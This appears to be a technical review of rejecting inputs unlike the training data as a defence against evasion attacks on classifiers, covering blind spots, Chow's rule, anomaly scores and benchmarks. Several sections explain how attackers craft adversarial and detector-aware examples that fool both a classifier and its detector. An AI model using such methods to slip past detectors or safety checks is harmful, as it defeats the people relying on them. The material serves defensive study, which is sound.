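# Rejecting inputs unlike the training data as a defence against evasion, and its limits

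## Evasion, blind spots and the option to reject

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail. Its designers fit it to labelled examples, then use it to label new inputs. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even one that resembles nothing in the training data, and an attacker can exploit this by submitting inputs designed to be misclassified. One family of defences lets the classifier reject inputs. If an input lies too far from the training data, the system withholds a label and either blocks the input or passes it to a person or a second system.

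Evasion attacks are older than the deep neural networks that made them famous. Biggio (2025), in *Wild Patterns*, a keynote lecture on twenty years of work in the field, starts their history in 2004, with attacks on linear classifiers such as early spam filters. Such a filter adds up one weight per word and blocks any message with a positive total. In Biggio's example, a stock-market spam scores +6. Misspelling two incriminating words as "St4rt" and "b4ng" removes 3 points, and adding the innocent word "campus" removes another 4, so the message gets through with a score of −1. Biggio describes the two decades since as "still small progress", which he links to the difficulty of testing defences reliably.

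### Two clusters and a line

Suppose every input is a point in a plane, with coordinates $x_1$ (across) and $x_2$ (up). Training examples of the left class form a round, bell-shaped cloud centred on (−2, 0), and those of the right class form an identical cloud centred on (2, 0). Each cloud has a variance of 2 in every direction, so most of it lies within three units of its centre and the two overlap somewhat around the origin. The training distribution, from which these points are drawn, is an even mixture of the two clouds.

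A classifier fitted to this data uses the vertical line $x_1 = 0$ as its boundary and labels everything to the right of it "right". It also reports a confidence, its estimate of the probability that the label is correct. For the right class, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$, which is 50% on the line and 98% at the centre of the right-hand cloud.

The plane stands in for a feature space, where a system compares inputs by their numerical descriptions. An image can be described by its raw pixels, but the description is often a layer of internal activations from a neural network. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) studied the iCub, a humanoid robot that uses such activations. A network turns each camera image into 4,096 numbers, and a separate, simpler classifier sorts the images using those numbers. The distance between two images in pixel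 space can be a poor guide to their distance in feature space. When Melis and colleagues moved images a distance of 10 in pixel space, random changes shifted the features by 0.022 on average, while changes of the same size chosen by an attack shifted them by 2.386, about a hundred times as far.

An evasion attack alters or chooses an input at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. The resulting input is called an adversarial example. The attacker usually works under a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed, and looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises $g(x+\delta)$ subject to $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where $g$ is the score for the true class. In the plane, an attacker with a budget of 1.5 can move a left-class point from (−1, 0) to (0.5, 0), where the classifier labels it "right".

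The attacker needs the slope of $g$ to know which way to push. A white-box attacker knows the slope and everything else about the model and its defence. This assumption deliberately favours the attacker. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, recommends it as the worst case. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) justifies it with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's safety should not depend on secrets that may leak.

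### Why empty regions carry labels

The point (6, 12) lies more than twelve units from either centre and far from every training example. The classifier still labels it "right", with a confidence above 99.999%. A blind spot is a region like this, where the classifier assigns a known class despite having little or no training data there.

Blind spots arise because training adjusts a classifier to minimise the training loss, a penalty summed over the training examples. A region without examples adds nothing to the sum. If the dividing line is bent to the right above $x_2 = 20$, many labels there flip from "right" to "left" while the loss barely changes. Biggio and Roli argue that training can assign such regions to any class without substantially increasing the loss, because most learning methods assume that training and test inputs come from the same source. Under that assumption the arbitrary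 labels are harmless, since almost no test input will land there. But an attacker need not draw inputs from the training distribution. Huang and colleagues, who call the assumption stationarity, regard its violation as the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms.

The term "blind spot" has been used in different senses. Huang and colleagues used it loosely for any attack a detector misses. Their examples include attacks that copy the statistics of normal network traffic, so a blind spot in their sense need not be an empty region. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which brought adversarial examples to the attention of deep-learning researchers and gave them that name, used "intrinsic blind spots" for pockets of low probability extremely close to ordinary images. These pockets are everywhere, but a random search almost never finds one.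 On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

Melis and colleagues cite both papers and use "blind spot" in the narrower sense that matters for rejection, a part of feature space far from the training data. Szegedy's pockets would count only if the tiny change in pixels produced a large change in features, which has to be measured.

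Valid inputs can lie far from the training data, which complicates every defence based on distance. Szegedy and colleagues point out that people want neural networks to label regions with no training examples nearby. A chair seen from a new angle may be far, pixel by pixel, from every training photograph, but the network should still call it a chair. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, use "blind spots" to mean regions that the training data covers thinly but that contain valid inputs. They reached these regions on handwritten digits just by scaling and shifting the pixel values, and attacks starting there succeeded against networks trained to resist adversarial examples. A rule that rejects everything in thinly covered regions will therefore reject some valid inputs too.

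### Confidence grows with distance

A classifier can be highly confident in a blind spot. The classifier in the plane has 73% confidence in "right" at (0.5, 10) and 99.995% at (5, 100), although the second point is ten times as far from the training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common kind of deep network, behave the same way. A ReLU network is built from units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. It produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into confidences by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. The theorem is that for almost any input $x$, the softmax confidence in some class tends to 1 as $x$ is multiplied by a larger and larger number $\alpha$.

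The proof is short. A ReLU unit has one kink and is otherwise straight, so the whole network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. Walk outwards from the origin in a straight line. Convexity means the walk cannot leave a region and later come back to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance it stays in a single one for good. There the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. Let $k$ be the class whose score rises fastest in this direction. Its confidence is

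$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}\exp\big(\alpha\langle v_l-v_k,\,x\rangle + a_l-a_k\big)}$$

and since every $\langle v_l - v_k, x\rangle$ is negative, each term of the sum shrinks to nothing as $\alpha$ grows.

The conditions are mild. No two classes may have the same vector $v$ in a region, and Hein and colleagues think identical vectors hardly ever occur in a normally trained network. The direction must also not make the scores of two classes tie exactly for fastest growth. In the plane example, such ties occur only straight up and straight down, where the confidence stays at 50% at any distance.

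A more serious limit is that pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much protection this gives in practice. They scaled up images of random noise until the network reported 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs. When they clipped the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the networks still reported confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of them.

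The effect depends on the architecture, and not all classifiers show it. In a radial basis function network, an older design, each class score is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions are close to zero, so the scores are too, and the confidence is spread almost evenly over the classes. Hein and colleagues also prove this and give an explicit distance beyond which it holds.

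Four years before the theorem, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had given examples of blind spots inside the valid range. They evolved images by repeatedly mutating a picture and keeping the new version if it raised the network's confidence in some class. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced images that a digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence but that looked to people like static or abstract strokes. A network trained on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, though for 45 of the 1,000 classes it still exceeded 99%. For evolved regular patterns the median was 88%, about the same as for natural photographs. These attacks have no perturbation budget, because there is no original image to stay close to.

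Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, and they explain why they didn't with a version of the loss argument. A classifier only has to separate the classes, so the region it assigns to "starfish" may be much larger than the region that photographs of starfish occupy, and an image deep inside it can score higher than any real starfish. They also tried adding the fooling images to the training set as a class of their own. For ImageNet, this cut the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. For digits, fifteen rounds of it did not help, even when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. The ImageNet improvement may be narrower than it looks, because the retrained network had learned to recognise the style of picture that their evolution software draws. It put 45 of 70 harmless, recognisable pictures from similar software into the fooling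 class.

### Two reasons to decline

A reject option lets a classifier answer "no decision" instead of naming a class. A classifier with a rule for when to use that option is a selective classifier. The idea long predates any concern with attackers. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C.-K. Chow in 1957 and states what is now Chow's rule, which is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below $1-\lambda_r$. Here $\lambda_r$ is the loss for refusing, on a scale where a wrong answer has loss 1 and a right answer has loss 0. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so refusing has the lower expected loss exactly when $1-p$ exceeds $\lambda_r$.

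With $\lambda_r$ set to 0.2, the classifier in the plane declines to label inputs when its confidence is below 80%. These inputs form an infinite vertical strip that extends about 0.7 units on either side of the line. The point (6, 12) is well outside the strip, so the classifier still labels it.

Chow's rule rejects ambiguous inputs. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from novelty rejection, called distance rejection in older papers, which refuses inputs too dissimilar to anything in the training set. More data can make an input less novel, but it won't resolve ambiguity where the classes overlap or where the model is too simple to fit the true boundary. Distance alone is not enough to determine whether an input is novel because the training set missed a legitimate case, a sensor broke, conditions changed, or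 somebody built the input to deceive the model.

Four points in the plane show that either reason can apply without the other.

| Point | Highest confidence | Distance to nearest centre | Reason to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 98% | 0 | none |
| (0, 0) | 50% | 2 | ambiguity |
| (6, 12) | over 99.999% | 12.6 | distance |
| (0, 12) | 50% | 12.2 | both |

The figure for (6, 12) is calculated correctly. With two identical bell-shaped clouds, $1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$ is the exact probability of the right-hand class at every point of the plane, given that the point came from the training distribution. If one of the two clouds did produce a point at (6, 12), it is far more likely to have been the right-hand one. But the condition that the point came from the training distribution fails here. Chow's rule depends on how probable each class is for a given input, whereas distance rejection depends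 on how probable such an input is in the first place. A classifier trained only to separate classes estimates only the first quantity. For the same reason, Hein and colleagues conclude that neither a reject option based on confidence nor a rescaling of the softmax can catch the faraway inputs of their theorem.

An input that does not come from the training distribution is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. To reject such inputs, a system computes an anomaly score, which is meant to grow as an input becomes less like the training data, and rejects any input whose score is above a threshold. In the plane, the score can be the distance to the nearest centre. The inputs under the threshold make up the accepted region. With a threshold of five units, this region is a pair of overlapping discs.

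### Two kinds of adversarial example

An attacker can move the left-class point at (−1, 0) by up to 10 units. The classifier's confidence in "right" rises fastest straight to the right, so an attacker who wants only to fool the classifier moves the point the full 10 units in that direction, to (9, 0). The classifier assigns the wrong class with near-total confidence, but the distance rule rejects the point because it is seven units from the nearest centre. An input that fools the classifier from a place where there is no data is called a blind-spot adversarial example.

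With a budget of only 3, the same attack ends at (2, 0), the centre of the right-hand cloud. Any threshold that rejects this point also rejects the most typical members of the right-hand class. The point is an indistinguishable example, meaning that its features match those of ordinary examples of another class.

Melis and colleagues treat blind-spot examples as a weakness of the classification algorithm, which a reject option can fix without changing the network that computes the features. They treat indistinguishable examples as a weakness of the features. If a picture of a detergent bottle and a picture of a cup yield the same 4,096 numbers, no method that uses only those numbers can separate them. The remedy is a different description of the image, which requires at least retraining the network. Biggio and Roli draw the same conclusion for learning algorithms in general. Changing the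 threshold therefore cannot remove this limit on distance rejection, and how much the defence achieves depends on which kind of example attackers can produce.

Attackers can aim for the second kind. An attacker who has a budget of 10 and knows about the distance rule has no reason to go as far as (9, 0) and can stop at (2, 0). An attack built to fool both the classifier and the detector is called a detector-aware or adaptive attack.

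### Measuring a defence that can refuse

The false rejection rate is the share of ordinary, unmanipulated inputs that the system rejects. In the plane, a threshold of five units rejects about 0.1% of ordinary points, and a threshold of three rejects about 8%. The tighter threshold is somewhat safer because it excludes points like (6, 0), which is four units from the nearest centre, but it still accepts (2, 0).

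A security evaluation curve plots accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget. Biggio and Roli want the whole curve because accuracy at a single budget can mislead. The more accurate of two classifiers at a budget of zero may be the worse one as soon as the attacker can make any substantial change. They also insist that the attack at each budget maximise confidence in the wrong class. Much of the literature on deep networks looked instead for the smallest change that flips the label, which is far too weak a test for a classifier with a reject option. The smallest such change to the point at (−1, 0) gives the wrong class a confidence barely above 50%, so Chow's rule would reject the point. A change of three units raises that confidence enough for the rule to accept it. Even a well-drawn curve shows only what the attacks tried so far can do, since, as Biggio notes, a failed attack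 does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

Papers on OOD detection mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Because it averages over all thresholds, a respectable value can hide a poor detector. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used low confidence as the anomaly score. Against photographs of house numbers the AUROC was 0.85. Yet with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, a false rejection rate of 5%, the network also accepted 78% of the house numbers. (Their tables list that 78% as the "false positive rate". Many other OOD papers use the same phrase for the false rejection rate, so it pays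 to check which class a paper counts as positive.)

AUROC also measures detection only on the given test inputs, without searching for harder ones. Plain noise images gave the same network an AUROC of 0.83. When Hein and colleagues used a search to adjust each noise image, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's confidence, the AUROC dropped to 0.035, far below guessing. In nearly every comparison, the detector now rated the tuned noise as more ordinary than a real photograph.

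## Ways to measure how unlike the training data an input is

Distance to the nearest centre worked as an anomaly score in the two-dimensional example because both clouds were round and equally wide. Real data rarely has this shape, and researchers have proposed dozens of other scores. Some use only the classifier's outputs, some measure where an input falls among the training examples in feature space, and some come from a separate model of the training data. In the formulas below, a larger value always means the input is less like the training data, so a few formulas have the opposite sign from the original papers.

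In these formulas, $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of an input $x$, $z_k(x)$ is the score, or logit, for class $k$ that a network's last layer computes from those features, and $p(k\mid x)$ is the softmax confidence in that class.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_k p(k\mid x)$$

Using a network's confidence as the score assumes that confidence will be low on inputs unlike the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that this assumption fails far from the data, but it also fails on everyday photographs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on ImageNet on pictures of striped surfaces. The networks were as confident about the stripes as about ImageNet photographs, so the score did about as well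 as guessing. Confidence also falls when a photograph shows two known classes at once, although nothing about the photograph is unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues used the score to separate such photographs from pictures of classes outside ImageNet, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same 88% confidence as logits of 3 and 1, although the larger pair suggests stronger evidence. The energy score keeps the overall level:

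$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_k \exp\big(z_k(x)/T\big)$$

Here $T$ is a constant, often 1. The larger pair has an energy of −10.1 and the smaller pair −3.1, so the smaller pair counts as less like the training data.

In the plane, energy fails to flag the same faraway point that confidence misses. Logits of $x_1$ and $-x_1$ reproduce the classifier's confidences exactly. With these logits, the empty point (6, 12) has an energy of −6.0, against −2.0 at the centre of the right-hand cloud, so it counts as more ordinary. Adding the same number to every logit also shifts the energy but leaves the confidences, and therefore the training loss, unchanged, so training does not determine the energy. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) points out that some classes get larger logits whatever the input, which adds noise, and subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. *Dataset Identity, Not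 Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports AUROCs for plain energy on 11 networks trained on ImageNet, ranging from 0.525, barely better than guessing, to 0.904.

### Distances in feature space

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike. Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the data's own spread:

$$M(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $M$ is a squared distance, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the features vary, individually and together, within a class.

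Take a single class with mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 across and a variance of 0.25 up and down. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to $M = x_1^2/4 + x_2^2/0.25$. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie two units from the mean in ordinary distance. But

$$M(2,0)=\frac{4}{4}=1,\qquad M(0,2)=\frac{4}{0.25}=16,$$

because two units across is one standard deviation and two units up is four. For bell-shaped data in two dimensions, the share of points with $M$ above $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. Setting that to 5% gives $t = 2\ln 20 \approx 5.99$. This cutoff accepts (2, 0) and rejects (0, 2). The accepted region is a flat ellipse that reaches 4.9 units to either side of the mean but only 1.2 units above and below it.

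Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class is one bell-shaped cloud. Suppose a class consists of front views and side views, which form tight clumps at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The class mean is then (0, 0), where there is no data. Because $M$ is zero at the mean, an OOD input there gets the best possible score.

Nearest-neighbour distance avoids any assumption about shape. The score is the distance from the input to its $k$-th closest training example $x_{(k)}$:

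$$r_k(x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_{(k)})\|$$

This value is about 3 in the gap between the two clumps, so a sensible threshold rejects the point. The drawback is the memory needed to store the features of every training example, which the system must search for each new input. Gursoy and Mansard note that ImageNet requires storing 1.28 million vectors.

How well the distance works also depends on the features. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on collections from a single domain, such as medical scans, satellite pictures or crops, using features from a network pretrained on varied images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the method let through 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images of unfamiliar classes from the same domain. The general-purpose features distinguished scans from satellite pictures much better than they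 distinguished one kind of scan from another.

### Densities, boundaries and reconstructions

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each of the $n$ training examples and adds the bumps up:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2h^2}\Big)$$

Kernel density estimation places a Gaussian bump on each training example and averages the bumps to get a density $\hat p(x)$. The anomaly score is $-\log\hat p(x)$. The bandwidth $h$ sets the width of the bumps. Too small a bandwidth makes every new input look anomalous, and too large a one gives high density to empty regions between training examples. For example, if the training examples sit on a line in two equal clumps at −2 and 2, a bandwidth of 3 gives the empty point 0 a density about 13% higher than either clump.

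A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around the data without estimating a density everywhere. Its score is

$$s(x)=\rho-\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),$$

where $k$ is usually the same kind of bump, and training chooses the offset $\rho$ and the weights $\alpha_i \ge 0$. Most weights usually come out as zero, so only examples on or outside the boundary count. A positive score means that the input is outside. A setting called $\nu$ caps the share of training examples that may fall outside, so $\nu = 0.05$ allows at most 5%. With one bump width for the whole space, the method struggles when classes differ in spread. A width broad enough to join up the scattered examples of a loose class leaves a generous margin around a tight one, and an unfamiliar class that falls inside the margin gets through.

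Reconstruction error measures how much an input changes when it is compressed and rebuilt. An encoder $e$ reduces the input to a few numbers, a decoder $g$ rebuilds the input from them, and the score is $\|x-g(e(x))\|^2$. Both parts learn from the training data, so a high score suggests an input unlike that data, but such inputs often get low scores too. In the flat ellipse example, the best single number for compressing the data is the horizontal coordinate. If the encoder keeps only that, the point (0, 2) gets an error of 4, while (100, 0), fifty standard deviations from the mean, gets an error of zero. Yang and colleagues expect the same problem with unfamiliar classes within a known domain, which may reconstruct about as well as the familiar ones.

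The remaining score, $-\log p_\theta(x)$, comes from a generative model, a network trained to assign a probability density to whole inputs. In theory it is the most principled choice because it directly estimates how probable an input is, so its failure on real images was a surprise.

### Setting the threshold

To turn a score into a rule, the designer picks a tolerable false rejection rate, scores a batch of ordinary inputs, and puts the threshold at the value that this share of them exceeds. For a rate of 5% and 1,000 inputs, the threshold goes between the 50th and 51st highest scores. *MM++* (2026) states the rule for a score $S$ that is high on ordinary inputs:

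$$P\big(S(x)\ge\tau \mid x\in\mathcal D_{\text{ID}}\big)=0.95$$

where $\mathcal D_{\text{ID}}$ is the ordinary data and $\tau$ the threshold. The cutoff of 5.99 was a shortcut that works only if the data really is bell-shaped and its mean and covariance are known. Counting works for any score. But the count involves no OOD inputs, so a 5% false rejection rate says nothing about how many OOD inputs will pass.

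The batch must not include data that the designer used to fit the detector. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, notes that a threshold set on the fitting data understates the true false rejection rate of a detector with a fitted covariance. The reason is that the fitted ellipse bends to suit the very points it came from. Fit a mean and covariance to $n$ bell-shaped points in $d$ dimensions (dividing by $n$ in the covariance), and those same points have an average $M$ of exactly $d$. Fresh points from the same source average

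$$\frac{d\,(n+1)}{n-d-2}.$$

When the mean and covariance are estimated from 202 Gaussian points in 100 dimensions, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100 for those points and 203 for new points from the same distribution. A threshold set on the fitting data would therefore reject a large share of ordinary inputs. With 100,000 points the difference almost vanishes. The problem is extreme for nearest-neighbour distance with $k=1$, because every training example is its own nearest neighbour. All the training scores are then zero, and a threshold set on them would reject almost every new input.

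Held-out data must also resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, which Gursoy and Mansard list as an assumption of their method. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the false rejection rate may jump even though the threshold has not changed. Sampling error matters less, since with 5,000 held-out inputs the standard error of a 5% rate is about 0.3 percentage points.

FPR@95, which many papers report, has the same double meaning as "false positive rate". Li and colleagues accept 95% of ordinary inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted. Gursoy and Mansard set the threshold to reject 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ordinary inputs that are also rejected. Setting a deployed threshold the second way requires knowing the OOD inputs in advance. From here on, "miss rate" means the share of OOD inputs accepted when 5% of ordinary inputs are rejected.

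### When OOD images get the higher likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in each image. A rule that rejected unlikely images would therefore reject CIFAR-10 images before house numbers.

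The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave handwritten digits 1.833 bits per dimension and new clothing pictures 2.958. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. However, the effect is not symmetric, because a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

Glow converts an image into a code with an invertible function $f$ and computes

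$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the codes of house numbers were slightly less likely than those of CIFAR-10 images, as they should be, but the stretching term more than offset this difference. House numbers still received higher likelihoods when they retrained Glow with a constant stretching term, so that term can't be the whole explanation. For this restricted model, they could explain the gap by the means and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the density.

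Even a perfectly correct density model can assign higher likelihood to OOD inputs than to ordinary ones, solely because the OOD inputs have lower variance. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of $d$ independent dimensions, the log density at $x$ is a constant minus $\|x\|^2/2$. Ordinary inputs have an average $\|x\|^2$ of $d$. OOD inputs with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 average $d/4$, so their log density is higher by $3d/8$ on average.

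*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a general explanation along these lines. In 3,072 dimensions, a bell-shaped density with variance 1 is highest at its mean, but nearly all samples lie about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$ units away from it. The region around the mean is so small that hardly any samples fall there, despite the high density. The inputs a distribution produces form its typical set, where $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average value, the entropy $H$. Results from real models fit this explanation. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything like a house number, and the clothing model never generated an all-black image, though it gave one the highest density of any input tested.

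The remedy is to reject inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely:

$$\left|\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}-\log p_\theta(x_j)-H\right|>\epsilon$$

With $m=1$ this tests a single input, and with larger $m$ a whole batch. (The threshold $\epsilon$ here is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) The test estimates $H$ from the training images and sets $\epsilon$ by repeatedly resampling held-out ones. It detected the OOD images in several of the hard cases, though results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically from one generative model to another. It cannot distinguish OOD data whose typical set lies inside that of the model, a limitation noted in the paper.

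Choi and colleagues, who had reported the same likelihood failure, considered typicality as an explanation and decided that it was not a crucial factor, according to a footnote in the typicality paper. Li and colleagues object that typicality can be defined in several ways, which lead to quite different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that a typicality test still reduces an input to a single number, so very different kinds of OOD input end up mixed together in the tails. The typical-set account also assumes that the learned density is accurate. A network that estimates the density badly away from its training data could produce the same pattern. Similar tests succeed with one model and fail with another, which suggests that estimation error is partly responsible.

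Li and colleagues think density is the wrong quantity to measure. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD depend on $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, and a model of ordinary data supplies only the denominator. In their example, ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Rejecting inputs with low density under the true curve gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it rejects −2 as readily as 2. A model that wrongly puts the peak far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they lie and reaches 0.921, the best possible.

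The same conflict appeared in real features. Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a bell-shaped density for each class. Each step of blending the fitted covariance towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, made the model fit the ordinary data worse but detect out-of-distribution inputs better.

### The argument from discarded features

Li and colleagues mainly criticise scores computed from classifiers. Training favours features that separate the known classes, so the network may drop a trait that marks an input as unlike the training data but doesn't help separate those classes. Two inputs that differ only in dropped traits then have identical features, and every score computed from those features, including confidence and energy, is the same for both.

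To demonstrate this, they trained a network to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), then showed it dogs. The network did not need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537. The dogs resemble the indistinguishable examples that Melis and colleagues described, but they are ordinary images that nobody had to search for.

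Yang and colleagues prove that in one idealised setting the network is certain to drop such traits. They divide an input into class features, which determine its label, and domain features, such as whatever makes a picture an X-ray, and assume the two are independent. All training data comes from one domain. Training looks for a representation $z$ that minimises

$$I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another, $y$ is the label and $\beta$ sets the exchange rate. Every bit that $z$ carries about the input therefore costs something, and only bits that help predict the label pay for themselves. Within a single domain the domain features predict nothing, so the optimal $z$ keeps none of them. Real networks compress less thoroughly than this, but the effect is visible. Detectors built on networks trained on medical images had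 a miss rate of 53% on handwritten digits, which no person would mistake for a scan.

Even when the features keep the necessary information, a detector has to find it among hundreds of irrelevant dimensions. Li and colleagues measured how much this matters by computing Mahalanobis distance from only the few combinations of features that best distinguished a given OOD dataset from in-distribution data. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best combinations for one dataset made detection of others worse, so choosing them would require knowing in advance what kind of OOD inputs the detector would face.

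Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness. In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It handled bottles and cans correctly but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained on internet-scale data, has much richer features than a classifier trained on three classes. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those features using labelled examples of both ordinary and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. Its AUROC was still more than five points below perfect on pictures of classes outside ImageNet.

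### Replies to the argument

Li and colleagues call that shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because the test classifier was linear and could only draw a flat boundary. A curved boundary might do better, so the true minimum shortfall may be smaller.

Evidence that an input is OOD often survives in the network. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examined 19 combinations of network and OOD class, covering images, text and documents. It disabled parts of each network and recorded how the internal activations shifted. A linear classifier trained on these records with OOD labels distinguished ordinary from OOD inputs with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors fitted only to ordinary data scored lower, by varying amounts. On scanned memos, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937, against 0.985 for the classifier with labels. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors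 scored between 0.51 and 0.60, against 0.882. These results weaken the claim about discarded features and strengthen the one about irrelevant features, since the network retained the information but the detectors had no way to identify which features carried it.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, reach a similar result with vision-language models, which learn from captions and place images and words in one feature space. They compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names, and treat the image as OOD if too much of the similarity falls on the other names. On a very hard set of OOD images, the best of eight models had a miss rate of 6.0% when the list held the true names of the OOD objects. With the best list that a designer could have drawn up in advance, the miss rate was about 51%. A detector in use would not have the true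 names, but the 6.0% shows that the features held the information needed to detect most of these images. For the weakest model, an older version of CLIP, the miss rate was 33.6% even with the true names, so some of its features had lost the distinction.

The information a network discards also depends on how it was trained. To keep the features that distinguish domains, Yang and colleagues first use a frozen, broadly pretrained network to reject inputs from other domains by nearest-neighbour distance. They then use features trained on the known classes to detect unfamiliar classes within the domain. Retraining the broad network on the narrow data loses much of the benefit, because the network then discards the domain features.

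None of this settles where a detector should look for differences, and examples of out-of-distribution (OOD) data help less than expected. Lee and Kang fitted a linear score to ordinary and OOD images using all the features of ImageNet networks. It reached an AUROC of 0.989 on new images from the same OOD dataset, but 0.917 on an OOD dataset it had not seen, only slightly above the 0.891 of a score that used no OOD data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of the score without OOD data. Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise a particular dataset. Li and colleagues are therefore right that a detector fitted to ordinary data has no general guarantee, but broad pretraining removes a good part of the difficulty they describe.

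### Benchmark standings in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores had an average miss rate of over 60% across 14 ImageNet-trained networks and several out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. Feature distances have since outperformed logit-based scores on ImageNet. The averages below are from Lee and Kang's October 2026 tests of 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 networks, using natural images not tuned to fool a score.

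| Score | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet miss rate | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.820 | 61% | 0.760 | 82% |
| Energy | 0.758 | 63% | 0.775 | 81% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.842 | 57% | 0.794 | 76% |
| ViM | 0.855 | 52% | 0.793 | 75% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.873 | 46% | 0.793 | 73% |
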